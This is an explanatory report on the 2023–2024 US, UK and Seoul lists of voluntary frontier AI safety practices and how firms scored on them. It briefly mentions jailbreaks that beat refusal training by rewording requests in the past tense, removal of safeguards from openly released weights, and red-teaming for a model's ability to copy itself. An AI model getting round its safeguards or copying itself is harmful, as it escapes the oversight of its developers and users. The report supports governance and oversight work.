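# Government lists of frontier AI safety practices, 2023 to 2024, and what they left out

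## Why governments asked AI firms for lists of safety practices

Between July 2023 and May 2024, the governments of the United States, the United Kingdom and South Korea published three lists of safety practices for companies building advanced AI. The first was a set of promises that the White House obtained from seven American companies. The second was a British catalogue of practices for companies to consider. The third, which Britain and South Korea announced together at a summit in Seoul, was a set of promises from sixteen companies in North America, Europe and Asia. None of the three was law. The promises were voluntary commitments, which companies made publicly to a government and could break without legal penalty.

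All three lists dealt with frontier AI. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defines this as general-purpose models, which can do many different kinds of task, that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, so the models it covers change as the technology improves. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text of the American promises, uses a slightly higher threshold. Where a promise mentions particular models, it applies only to those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model then released.

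A few other terms recur in all the lists. An AI model is a program that has learned from data. Its model weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights, including a thief, can run the model and may be able to remove its safeguards. Before release, a company can run a model evaluation, which tests what the model can do or how it tends to behave. It can also try red-teaming, in which testers try to misuse or break the model as an adversary would. Alignment means making an AI system act as its designers and users intend; the British document also calls this controllability.

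A mitigation is any measure that lowers a risk, such as a content filter or a better lock on the server room. A risk threshold is a level of risk or capability, set in advance, beyond which a company must add mitigations or stop. Companies publish safety frameworks that set out their thresholds, their mitigations and what they will do if they reach a threshold. Provenance marking uses watermarks and attached data to show whether AI made a picture, recording or text.

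### Two explanations of why AI is unsafe

People who agree that frontier AI is unsafe can still disagree about why. One view, called the adoption gap, is that it is unsafe mainly because firms do not apply known safety measures. For example, suppose a company lets any of its engineers copy the weights of an unreleased model. It could fix this without new research by restricting access to staff whose jobs require it, a step that the American promises include.

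The other view, the knowledge gap, is that AI is unsafe mainly because nobody has discovered the measures that would make it safe, or shown that they work. Suppose the same company trains its model to refuse requests for dangerous instructions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which testers got past this kind of training by rewording the request, for example by putting it in the past tense. The model can still give out the instructions, even if the company has applied the measure diligently.

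The right remedy depends on whether the main problem is that firms don't adopt known safety practices or that effective practices are not yet known. If the problem is adoption, the remedy is pressure on firms through publicity, inspection or fines, and a list helps because anyone can compare it with what a firm does and see what is missing. If the problem is knowledge, pressure mostly leads firms to do more of what doesn't work. Governments would then do better to fund research, or to hold back the development or release of models until that research produces effective measures. A government that mistakes a knowledge gap for an adoption gap may praise firms that follow every listed practice but still sell dangerous products. The opposite mistake may lead it to fund years of research while firms neglect known precautions, such as securing model weights.

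Gaps in scientific understanding and market failures probably both exist. Bengio and colleagues, who drew on more than 100 experts, treat them as separate obstacles. They write that developers cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid a given harmful behaviour. In the market, a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival.

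The two obstacles are connected. Many of the harms from AI fall on people other than the firm and its customers, so the firm has too little reason to pay for research that would prevent them. Pressure on firms might therefore also produce some of the missing knowledge. This is a reason to favour lists, but only if the pressure leads firms to find out what works.

By early 2026 several leading developers had voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues still found only limited evidence that risk management practices reduce risk in the real world. They attributed this partly to a lack of incident reporting and monitoring, so the practices may still work. The finding shows that firms can adopt a practice widely without anyone learning how well it works. Researchers who start from this gap in knowledge write lists of research priorities instead of safety practices, such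 as the one Casper and Mindermann (2026) wrote with an international steering committee in *Singapore Consensus 2026*.

### Why governments acted in 2023, and why they chose promises

By the spring of 2023, millions of people were using products built on new AI models. Some of the companies behind them had also become more open about their goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed human performance across a wide range of mental tasks. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) observed in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* that AGI, once a fringe subject, had entered public debate and politics. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press, in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, that investment had surged in tools that write human-like text and produce images, and that the public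 was both fascinated and concerned.

In early May Vice President Kamala Harris invited the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies to the White House to discuss the risks of AI. On 21 July President Joe Biden appeared with the leaders of seven companies to announce their promises. According to the White House transcript, he expected more technological change in the next ten years, or even the next few, than in the previous fifty. He added that social media had already shown the harm powerful technology can do without safeguards.

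Britain asked AI firms for their safety practices as it prepared to host the first international AI Safety Summit, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) listed promoting best practice as one of the summit's purposes, and left wider harms such as bias and misinformation to international processes already under way. In September, Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan asked leading firms to publish their safety policies. The government published its own catalogue of safety practices on the same day as the firms' replies.

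The usual reason given for seeking voluntary commitments instead of passing a law was speed. ITIF's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US Strike the Right Balance* (2023), a statement from a Washington think tank, argued that the technology was moving fast and that officials and firms can write and revise voluntary commitments much faster than legislators can do the same with laws. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), from the law firm DWT, also expected binding rules to take time and the commitments to provide some accountability in the meantime.

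American officials presented the promises as a stopgap. The companies intended to keep them until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and the White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. According to Roll Call's *Companies have pledged safe AI development, White House says* (2023), an executive order was in preparation, and the Senate majority leader, Charles Schumer, welcomed the promises but insisted that legislation was needed. In Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay 'Vigilant' on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards*, Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, called AI "a moving target", and he and other officials conceded that they would struggle to keep up with it without stricter rules from Congress and money for regulators.

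Another reason for British ministers was that they did not want to stifle innovation. They presented their catalogue as a set of options, required no particular combination, and wrote that companies were best placed to judge which practices applied.

Haste left gaps in the American promises. Some called for outside oversight of AI systems but, as O'Brien and Miller pointed out, did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Haste also affected what could go on a list. Biden said that the companies would implement their promises immediately, and a company can start immediately only on something it already knows how to begin. An unsolved problem fits badly into such a promise, since the most a firm can offer is to work on it. The form of the lists therefore favoured closing the adoption gap over solving open problems, whatever the drafters believed.

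The drafters had doubts about the practices they listed. The White House text describes the evaluation of models, including red-teaming, as an open area of scientific inquiry. British officials warned that some items in their catalogue might prove technically infeasible. *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the UK government's announcement on the day the catalogue appeared, stated that best practices for frontier AI did not yet exist. Less than two weeks later, a minister told legislators that the government had published the catalogue "to share best practice", according to the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The following May, sixteen companies promised to implement "current best practices", as recorded in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The field may have matured a great deal in seven months, but it is at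 least as likely that people began using the phrase before the evidence supported it.

### What 51 experts agreed on

The confidence behind the phrase "best practice" came partly from expert opinion. The fullest record of that opinion from before the first list is a survey by Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They saw regulation as a sequence in which companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies write them down, and legislators turn the standards into law. They intended the survey to help best practices emerge.

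Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, the researchers invited 92 people, chosen individually for their expertise in AGI safety and governance, to take a survey, and 51 responded (55.4%). Of the respondents, 25 worked at AI companies, 13 in academia and 13 at think tanks or other non-profits. Each saw up to 50 statements of the form "AGI labs should do X" and rated them on a five-point scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), or chose "I don't know". The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds a statement.

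On average, 85.2% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed that companies should follow a given practice, and 4.6% disagreed. The mean score was 1.39, where 0 is neutral. External red-teaming, third-party audits, pre-release risk assessments and tests for dangerous capabilities each had 98% agreement. Even the least popular practice, notifying competitors before releasing a powerful model, scored 0.4. Company employees agreed more strongly overall (1.54) than academics (1.16) or people from civil society (1.36), though these groups are small.

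A survey result like this is useful to a government because it shows that a proposal will not meet widespread opposition from experts. It can also reveal practices that experts support but companies have not adopted. For instance, the respondents favoured giving each company a chief risk officer, a board risk committee and an internal audit team. These are established ways of running a firm, but Schuett and colleagues found no public sign that any of the leading AI companies had them.

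Agreement cannot show that a practice works. The question was whether companies should do something, not whether doing it would reduce the risk or whether anyone knew how to do it well. The statement that companies should implement "state-of-the-art safety and alignment techniques" scored 1.7, but someone who thinks the state of the art is hopeless can strongly agree with it. Doctors can likewise agree that hospitals should give patients with a new disease the best drug available without knowing whether it cures anyone.

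Experts' agreement on a practice was only weak evidence that it worked, because the field had little record of trials and accidents to learn from. Months later, British officials were still writing that no accepted evaluation methods existed for many relevant properties of models. The survey also did not ask people why they endorsed a practice.

Schuett and colleagues suspected that abstract wording had raised the level of agreement, but they considered this a strength because others could work out the details later. Agreement seems to have depended a lot on those details. "Appropriate safety restrictions" on released models scored 1.8, while specific restrictions, such as starting with a small number of users, scored between 1.2 and 1.3. They also thought that their sample leaned towards people they already knew, and that later surveys should include specialists from fields such as aviation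 and nuclear safety.

Twenty-one of the people invited to take the survey attended an online workshop on 5 May 2023. When asked what stood in the way of best practices, one participant separated obstacles to determining what the best practices are from obstacles to spreading them. The group listed the lack of good criteria for judging audits and capability tests, and the speed at which the field was changing, as obstacles of the first kind. It listed the incentive to race, and the fear that a firm which gave up profit for safety would do so alone, as obstacles of the second kind. This is nearly the same as the distinction between the knowledge gap and the adoption gap, and it was made two months before the first government list. The participants also listed open questions, including how to design a test that could show that an AI system is not aligned.

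### The three lists in order

- **21 July 2023:** the White House announces voluntary commitments from seven American companies.
- **27 October 2023:** the UK government publishes "Emerging processes for frontier AI safety", days before the Bletchley Park summit.
- **21 May 2024:** the UK and South Korea announce the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, with sixteen signatories; the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records further companies by February 2025.

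## The White House commitments of July 2023 and how firms scored on them

On 21 July 2023, seven companies agreed to a three-page text containing eight numbered promises, grouped under safety, security and trust. The promises vary considerably in how much they require. Some require something that a firm either has or lacks, such as a programme for catching employees who steal model weights. One requires published reports. Others require research, but a firm can keep those promises by doing almost any amount of it.

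### What the eight promises ask for

The two security promises in the White House text are the most definite. First, a signatory agrees to treat the weights of its unreleased models as core intellectual property. It will restrict access to them, keep them in a secure environment and run a programme to detect insider threats. Second, it agrees to reward outsiders who report weaknesses in its AI systems, either through a new bounty, contest or prize, or by extending its existing bug bounty (a scheme that pays people for reporting flaws in software) to cover AI. An inspector with access to the company could check fairly quickly whether it had done these things, though perhaps not how well.

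Under the commitment to share information about risks, a signatory must set up or join a forum that develops common safety standards, but each firm decides what to tell the other members. The forum "can" help members exchange information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, though it is not required to.

Signatories also commit to publishing a report on each significant new model they release. The report should cover the model's capabilities and limitations, suitable uses, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of the firm's safety evaluations and adversarial tests. A firm may withhold findings about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible, and the text does not require anyone else to check that judgement.

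The firms committed to red-teaming, in which their own staff and independent experts test major new models. The testers are to pay attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the use of tools and physical equipment, a model's ability to copy itself, and societal harms such as discrimination. The same commitment acknowledges that "more work remains to be done" on evaluation methods and requires the firms to contribute to that work, including through research on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs.

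Signatories promise to test their models and to help work out how to test them. A company can keep the first promise by running a poor test. None of the eight commitments covers what to do when a test finds something alarming, except that the company should publish the result unless doing so would be irresponsible. The company may then release the model.

The remaining promises are closer to research programmes. Signatories will develop "robust" ways of showing that AI made a recording or picture, though not written text, and tools for checking whether an item came from their own systems. The duty applies to systems that a firm introduces after it has developed its watermark, and the drafters set no deadline for developing one. Another promise commits firms "generally" to advancing safety research and privacy, protecting children and empowering their trust and safety teams, the staff who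 deal with abuse of a product. The last promise, which may well be worth keeping but isn't a safeguard, is to support AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and to help students, workers and citizens learn about the technology.

The commitments document calls the list a first step, and its introduction says that managing the risks would take "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement".

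### Which models the promises cover

A scope clause limits at least part of five promises: red-teaming, model weights, bounties, provenance marking and reports. In July the clause covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it listed GPT-4 among the models at that frontier.

Within days of the July 2023 commitments, Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, pointed out that they left out any system no more capable than GPT-4, and apparently narrow systems as well, however good they were at one task. He made the point in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). One of the seven signatories could therefore release a model that was clearly better than anything it had made before, but a little weaker than GPT-4, without independent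 red-teaming or a published report, and still keep its promises.

The version that a second group of companies signed in September changed the comparison. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the clause covers models more powerful than the most advanced one the signatory itself has produced. It would therefore cover the new model in the example, which beats the firm's own previous best. Without this change, a firm well behind OpenAI could have signed in September and taken on very few obligations.

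The September clause also has a gap, because it compares a new model's capability with that of the firm's last model, which is a poor measure of how much harm the new one can do. If OpenAI had signed it and then released a cheaper model slightly weaker than GPT-4, the clause would not have covered that model even if many millions of people used it.

The word "current" in the July commitments is also ambiguous. It could refer to the day the commitments were signed, in which case they permanently cover every model better than GPT-4. It could also refer to the day a model is released, in which case they cover only a model that is better than every rival on the market. Under the second reading, a firm whose models were always a close second would never have to produce a report.

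The September text widened the scope but softened some duties. It added that firms have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI. Red-teamers need to consider the listed dangers only where they are relevant to a model's capabilities and use. Red-teaming and information sharing must be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contracts. These qualifications are reasonable, but each gives a signatory another reason to say that a promise doesn't apply to it.

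### Who signed, and what critics noticed

The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Fist still thought the short list meaningful because these firms included most of those with the expertise and supercomputers to build frontier models. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, after launching its Apple Intelligence features (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*).

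Officials worked out the terms of the commitments in consultation with technology executives, according to *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. When the White House announced the second round of commitments, it said that after the May 2023 meeting at the White House, officials had held another at the companies' request, on cybersecurity threats and best practices. The White House also consulted 20 other governments while developing the text.

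The companies' role in the commitments drew criticism. In Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), an NPR report, the law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa objected that people with a financial stake in AI were leading the conversation about how to control it. The political economist Victor Menaldo added that established firms like such arrangements because they expect the rules to favour them. His point has some merit, although a voluntary promise does little to keep newcomers out, since they can ignore it without penalty. The concern applies better to the licensing of highly capable models, which Microsoft endorsed the same day, as O'Brien and Miller reported.

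Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete", in remarks quoted in VOA's *AI Firms Strike Deal With White House on Safety Guidelines* (2023). His chief of staff, Jeff Zients, said the government would use "every lever" it had to enforce them but also needed legislation, according to a report carried by Michigan Public. The advocacy group EPIC pointed out in its statement, *White House Announces New Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, that the announcement gave no way to hold companies to their word, and asked Congress and regulators for enforceable rules.

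The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, added that firms should release model weights only when they intend to and have considered the security risks. Paul Scharre of CNAS called this line "a gaping hole". A firm can keep this promise and still publish its weights, and anyone can then strip out the model's safeguards. Meta had released the weights of Llama 2 that week, and Scharre noted that an uncensored version of one variant appeared online within a day.

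His colleague Caleb Withers welcomed the emphasis on outside testing because, he wrote, there was no straightforward way to identify the full extent of a model's dangerous capabilities. This gap in knowledge also limits what testing can achieve, even if firms keep their promise to test.

It was also uncertain whether the commitments would lead to law. The Centre for the Governance of AI wrote in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that they could become a basis for regulation or an obstacle to it.

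### The first anniversary

A year later, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of her article, she found that firms had adopted technical measures such as red-teaming and watermarks and had invested in safety research, but she found less evidence on information sharing, outside reports of flaws and public reporting. She relied mainly on the companies' own brief replies, along with comments from outside researchers.

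*AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, was harsher. It relied largely on Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked AI companies' safety practices. He thought most companies were technically meeting most of the promises, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta all had bug bounties but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. He said the promise was worded so vaguely that a bounty with many such exclusions arguably complied.

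Some failures looked clearer. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments list as something to examine. A Meta spokesperson told Transformer that the company instead tested for autonomous hacking ability, which could be a precursor to self-copying. The article also repeated a whistleblower's account, first published in the Washington Post, that OpenAI had rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in a week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. If that is right, OpenAI red-teamed the model as promised but learned less from it than it should have.

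### Sixteen firms and 480 judgements

In 2025, Wang and colleagues made the most thorough check, breaking the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators. They based each indicator on the wording of the White House text and wrote between two and seven for each promise. For example, the three indicators for the promise on model weights are whether the firm keeps weights in a secure environment, runs an insider-threat programme, and limits access to staff who need it.

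With 16 firms, this made 480 judgements. Two of the researchers scored each one independently, giving a 1 if they found a public document showing that the firm had done what was asked and a 0 if not. They used only what the firms had published by 31 December 2024, and left out leaks, journalism and outside analysis. They searched the firms' documents by hand and used an AI search tool to find more. For questions about a particular model, they looked at the firm's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3.

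The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people who answered yes-or-no questions by tossing coins would agree about half the time. The researchers attribute the disagreements to ambiguous promises and uneven detail in the firms' documents. A company and a regulator can be expected to disagree as well, since two careful readers with the same documents disagreed on a quarter of the answers.

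The average score was 53% according to the table of individual marks, but 52% according to the abstract. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 marks out of 30). In the same table, Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple scored lowest, with 13% (four marks), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged less than 45%.

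Wang and colleagues give these averages for each promise:

| Promise | Kind of promise | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | Develop a technique and use it | 92% |
| Publishing reports on models | Report | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Open-ended research | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | Action, with the content left open | 53% |
| Red-teaming | Action, with unsettled methods | 35% |
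| Helping with society's greatest challenges | Open-ended support | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | Definite action | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | Definite action | 17% or 23% |

Firms scored lowest on the most definite promises. Some firms may not have kept these promises, but the study's method also raises scores for vague promises and lowers them for definite ones. Almost any relevant activity can satisfy a promise to advance research, and 12 of the 16 firms earned the mark for advancing AI safety research. OpenAI earned it for its Preparedness Framework, a policy for handling risk.

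By contrast, the 34% score for the promise to reward outside reports of flaws understates how many firms kept it. The White House text lets a firm either set up a new bounty or add AI to an old one. Wang and colleagues scored these as two separate questions, so a firm that kept its promise by doing one could score only 50%. Eight firms, half of the signatories, did at least one of the two and so kept the promise as written.

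Watermarking had the highest average score of any promise, but the scoring method raised that average. Several signatories, including Anthropic, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI, had no flagship model that produced sound or pictures, and the researchers gave them full marks on the four questions about marking instead of leaving those questions out. Amazon likewise got its mark for audio because its Nova models did not generate any. Firms that did make such models averaged about 84%, which was still the highest for any promise. Many of them used Content Credentials, an industry standard for attaching a record of origin to a file, though Apple, which also made such models, scored zero. The scores do not measure whether these marks survive a determined attempt to remove them.

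Default marks also explain why Wang and colleagues give two average scores for the protection of model weights, 17% in the abstract and 23% in the table of scores. The difference comes from Palantir, which sells software platforms and, to the researchers' knowledge, does not develop frontier models. In the appendix, they therefore give it all three marks for weight security, but elsewhere in the paper they list it among eleven firms that scored zero.

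Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two marks each and Amazon and Google one each, for a total of eight out of a possible 48, or 17%. Palantir's three marks raise the total to 11, or 23%. The 17% figure better reflects what firms disclosed, because Palantir's marks do not correspond to any security measure. Excluding Palantir from the calculation entirely gives 18%.

Palantir received half of its 14 marks by default, on questions that did not apply to it. On the 23 questions that did apply, it earned seven marks, or 30%, compared with its official score of 47%. Scale AI, which the researchers also judged on a platform, got no such allowance for weight security and scored zero. Wang and colleagues sensibly conclude that governments should write different commitments for firms in different lines of business.

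Other marks depend on what the researchers chose to count. Salesforce had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no credit for them, because its documents did not show that they covered the right risks. Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned the mark for external red-teaming by taking part in one public challenge, at the DEF CON hacking convention in Las Vegas in August 2023. The White House text asks for expert testing of all major releases, but the challenge can't have tested the flagship models on which the study otherwise judged Nvidia and Stability AI, because it took place before those models existed.

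The researchers also gave Meta the mark for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, though they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They credited steps in the right direction even when a firm was also doing something that worked against the same goal. They wondered whether promises this broad mean much.

The six signatories that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places with an average of 74%, while the other ten averaged about 40%. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Membership itself earned a firm two marks for sharing information, worth about seven percentage points, but most of the gap remains without them. The forum may not be responsible for the rest, because its members are also the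 largest developers, with the most staff to write reports and the most journalists asking for them.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented red-teaming in every area the text lists. They were also the only firms to get the mark for sharing information with government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, examine their models. Anthropic was the only firm to earn the mark for an insider-threat programme, apart from Palantir, which received it by default. No firm earned the mark for helping citizens understand AI.

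### What a score can say about conduct

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a firm that scored zero may still have met the commitment without disclosing it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the companies never promised to make their compliance public, apart from publishing reports on their models.

The lowest average score in the study was for securing model weights. It is also among the least informative about what firms actually do, because this is where they have the best reason not to disclose how they protect something valuable. A score of 1, by contrast, could overstate what a firm does, because it shows only that the firm described a practice. The researchers could not check inside the firm whether the description was accurate.

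The two checks disagree about OpenAI's bug bounty, even though its terms are public. Transformer reported that the bounty excluded problems with OpenAI's models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on bounties, saying it had expanded the scheme to include such problems, and cited an OpenAI page from 2023.

The promise to publish reports is the exception, because a firm that publishes nothing has failed to do what it said it would, at least for models within the scope clause. All 16 firms described what their models could do, which helps to sell them. Five had published the results of adversarial testing on their flagship model, and five had published safety evaluations that satisfied the researchers. The standard for safety evaluations was demanding. Nvidia published some but got no mark because none covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. Even so, many firms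 left out the parts of the report that were most likely to embarrass them.

The study also doesn't show whether the promises changed anything. It scores each firm once, at the end of 2024, with no earlier scores and no similar group of non-signatories for comparison. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* suggested at the time that the companies might already be following most of the terms. If so, a high score in 2024 could reflect what a firm would have done anyway. The July signatories' better scores don't settle this, because the White House approached the leading developers first. Wang and colleagues suspect that these firms' existing business practices fitted the promises better.

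The scores are weak evidence of how safe the models are. A firm could earn all 30 marks with a dangerous model, provided that it tested the model, published what it found and secured the weights. The study measures, roughly, the part of the adoption gap that outsiders can see.

### Why promises need a duty to report

These difficulties come mostly from the way the White House designed the promises. Suppose two companies promise to run an insider-threat programme. One runs an excellent programme but says nothing about it, and the other never starts. Journalists and academics cannot tell the two apart, however diligent they are. The second company saves money and keeps its reputation, while the first gets no credit for what it spent.

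Now suppose that each firm had also promised to publish an account of its programme within six months. The careless firm would then have to admit that it had done nothing, miss the deadline or lie, all of which are riskier than silence. A duty to report makes a missing document count as evidence, which it otherwise would not. Wang and colleagues recommend something similar, a transparency report six months after signing that sets out what the firm has done about each promise. They also want each promise to state what evidence would be enough to show that a firm had kept it.

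In February 2024, 27 AI companies and social media platforms signed an accord on AI-generated disinformation in elections. A year later, the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, similarly argued in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) that voluntary commitments were no substitute for enforceable regulations and external oversight.

Reports can be false or flattering. Grant Fergusson of EPIC told Transformer that even where companies claimed comprehensive red-teaming, outsiders did not know the results or exactly what the testers had looked for. In the first week, Fist had asked for a way for companies to prove that they had met a commitment, especially in security, where doing something on paper may be very different from doing it well enough. Reporting needs to be backed by inspection, or at least the prospect of it, and the White House text provides for neither.

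The companies' best objection is that disclosure can do damage, especially when it concerns security. Wang and colleagues answer that each of their three questions on weight security was met by at least one firm, so the others could disclose more without giving anything important away. That is persuasive about basic facts, such as whether a company has an insider-threat programme, which would tell a thief very little. The objection has force when it comes to how the programme works. But a company can show an official or auditor in confidence what it would be unwise to publish, so the need for secrecy doesn't justify having no report. Some companies already let a government institute test their unreleased models.

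### Whether the pledges still stand

The July 2023 commitments probably still apply on paper. They were to last until regulation replaced them, though the text does not specify whose regulation, so it is unclear whether a European or Californian law would end them. But the administration that obtained them has left office, and nobody updates the archived White House pages that record them.

Anthropic deleted the pledges from its website in early 2025, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), which cited the watchdog group The Midas Project. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, said it still intended to honour them. The deletion was awkward because Wang and colleagues hold up Anthropic's web page on its voluntary commitments, which matched each promise to what the company had done about it,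 as a model for other firms.

That August, Anthropic (2025) published an overview of how it was "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments, organised by area of work because the agreements overlapped so much. A later version of its web page, *Voluntary Commitments*, links the company's certified AI management system to the Seoul commitments, a G7 code of conduct and other agreements.

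## The UK's catalogue of 42 practices and the firms' replies

Companies that signed the White House promises did not have to explain publicly how they were keeping them. In September 2023, before the summit at Bletchley Park, the UK's Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked companies for that kind of explanation. Replying was voluntary, but a missing reply would have been easy to notice. The UK government page that links to the replies lists seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

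The firms' replies came out on 27 October, together with the government's catalogue of what a good safety policy might contain. The catalogue lists 42 practices under nine headings, which officials called processes.

Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) gives answers from a letter dated 5 October, three weeks before the catalogue appeared. Google DeepMind (2023) mentioned seven areas that the government had asked about, while Anthropic and Microsoft counted nine. Officials showed the firms the catalogue before publishing it, but did not say when. According to UK Parliament records, a minister later told legislators that the firms had responded to the catalogue by publishing their policies. That is doubtful in Anthropic's case, because its answers were to broad questions and the 42 practices became public only afterwards.

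### What the catalogue contains

| Process | Number of practices | One of the practices | On the White House list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | 7 | Set risk thresholds in advance | No |
| Model evaluations and red-teaming | 4 | Let independent outsiders test models, especially before release | Yes |
| Model reporting and information sharing | 3 | Share details of a model before and during training, and before release | Yes |
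| Security controls, including securing model weights | 8 | Monitor systems for signs of an attack | Yes |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | 3 | Publish a clear way for outsiders to report faults | Yes |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | 3 | Explore watermarks that survive attempts to remove them | Yes |
| Prioritising research on risks posed by AI | 4 | Conduct research to advance AI safety | Yes |
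| Preventing and monitoring model misuse | 6 | Filter both users' requests and the model's answers | No |
| Data input controls and audits | 4 | Check training data before using it | No |

The UK government said that six of the nine processes came from the promises firms had made to the White House in July. Those six cover seven of the eight promises, because officials merged the promises on sharing information and publishing reports into one process. They left out the promise to help with problems such as cancer and climate change. Google DeepMind included it in a closing section of its reply, called "AI for Good".

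British officials went into much more detail, even where the subject was the same. The White House asked for testing by independent experts. The catalogue describes what those experts would need to do the job well: enough time, permission to fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples), and access to a version without its safeguards. A tester who sees only the finished product can't tell how dangerous the model would be if a thief stole the weights and removed the safeguards.

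In another of the catalogue's practices, a firm tells the government about a frontier model before training it. The firm describes the model, states how much computing power it plans to use, and gives its reasons for thinking the training run is safe enough to carry out. This practice would have stood out in the American text, because the White House promises on testing and reporting apply mainly to models that already exist.

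### Seven steps and a worked threshold

The first process, responsible capability scaling, is a plan for what a firm will do as its models become more powerful. As an example of an objective, officials suggested not deploying a system that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud. Suppose a firm adopts this for cyberattacks. With invented numbers, the seven steps might go like this:

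1. Before training a new model, the firm assesses the risk. It tests its previous model on hacking tasks and asks security experts what a stronger one might be able to do. It keeps monitoring the new model after release.
2. It sets a threshold. Nobody can check for a "significant" increase in risk, so the firm chooses something observable: the model breaks into 10 of 50 test networks without human help. It also sets a lower, buffer threshold of five networks, so that a sudden improvement is less likely to carry the model past ten before the firm has reacted.
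3. It commits to specific mitigations at that threshold, such as tighter security for the weights and identity checks on users. Once they are in place, it assesses the risk that remains. It tells the government when the model reaches the threshold and again before releasing it.
4. It fits the mitigations to each stage. The weights need protection before the firm's own staff start using the model, whereas checks on customers can wait until there are customers. The firm tries small, reversible releases before large ones.
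5. It prepares to pause. If the model breaks into ten networks and the promised security isn't ready, the firm stops training or restricts access. It has already warned customers that this could happen.
6. It tells the government and other AI companies how it assesses and reduces risk.
7. It makes people accountable. The board approves the policy, named individuals answer for the main decisions, and outsiders check that the firm has done what it said.

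This procedure is sensible, but it doesn't ensure that the threshold is a good one. A firm could replace ten networks with 45 and still carry out all seven steps. Officials suggested that firms consult governments and other outsiders when setting thresholds, and mentioned that a firm might accept a risk only once it was "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard common in British safety regulation. They did not propose a number, or say who should decide if the firm and the government disagreed.

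The second step has a further difficulty. Officials wanted thresholds precise enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached them. But they acknowledged that firms were unlikely to be able to design tests that detected all the identified risks reliably enough, and suggested also considering expert forecasts and unexpected findings. That is good advice, but it makes the thresholds less precise, because people who agree on a count of networks can still disagree about a forecast.

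The fifth step asks a firm to be ready to stop alone, whether or not its rivals do.

### Doubts beneath the headings

Officials called the catalogue a menu and warned that some practices might prove infeasible. They also raised specific doubts about almost every process. They said it was unclear how reliable or predictive current evaluations were, and that it could be unclear how to fix a fault found in a model. It was possible to get around every method of identifying AI-made material. Removing a dangerous subject from the training data would not always stop a model from working it out. The "relevant government authorities" meant to receive the firms' reports might not exist yet.

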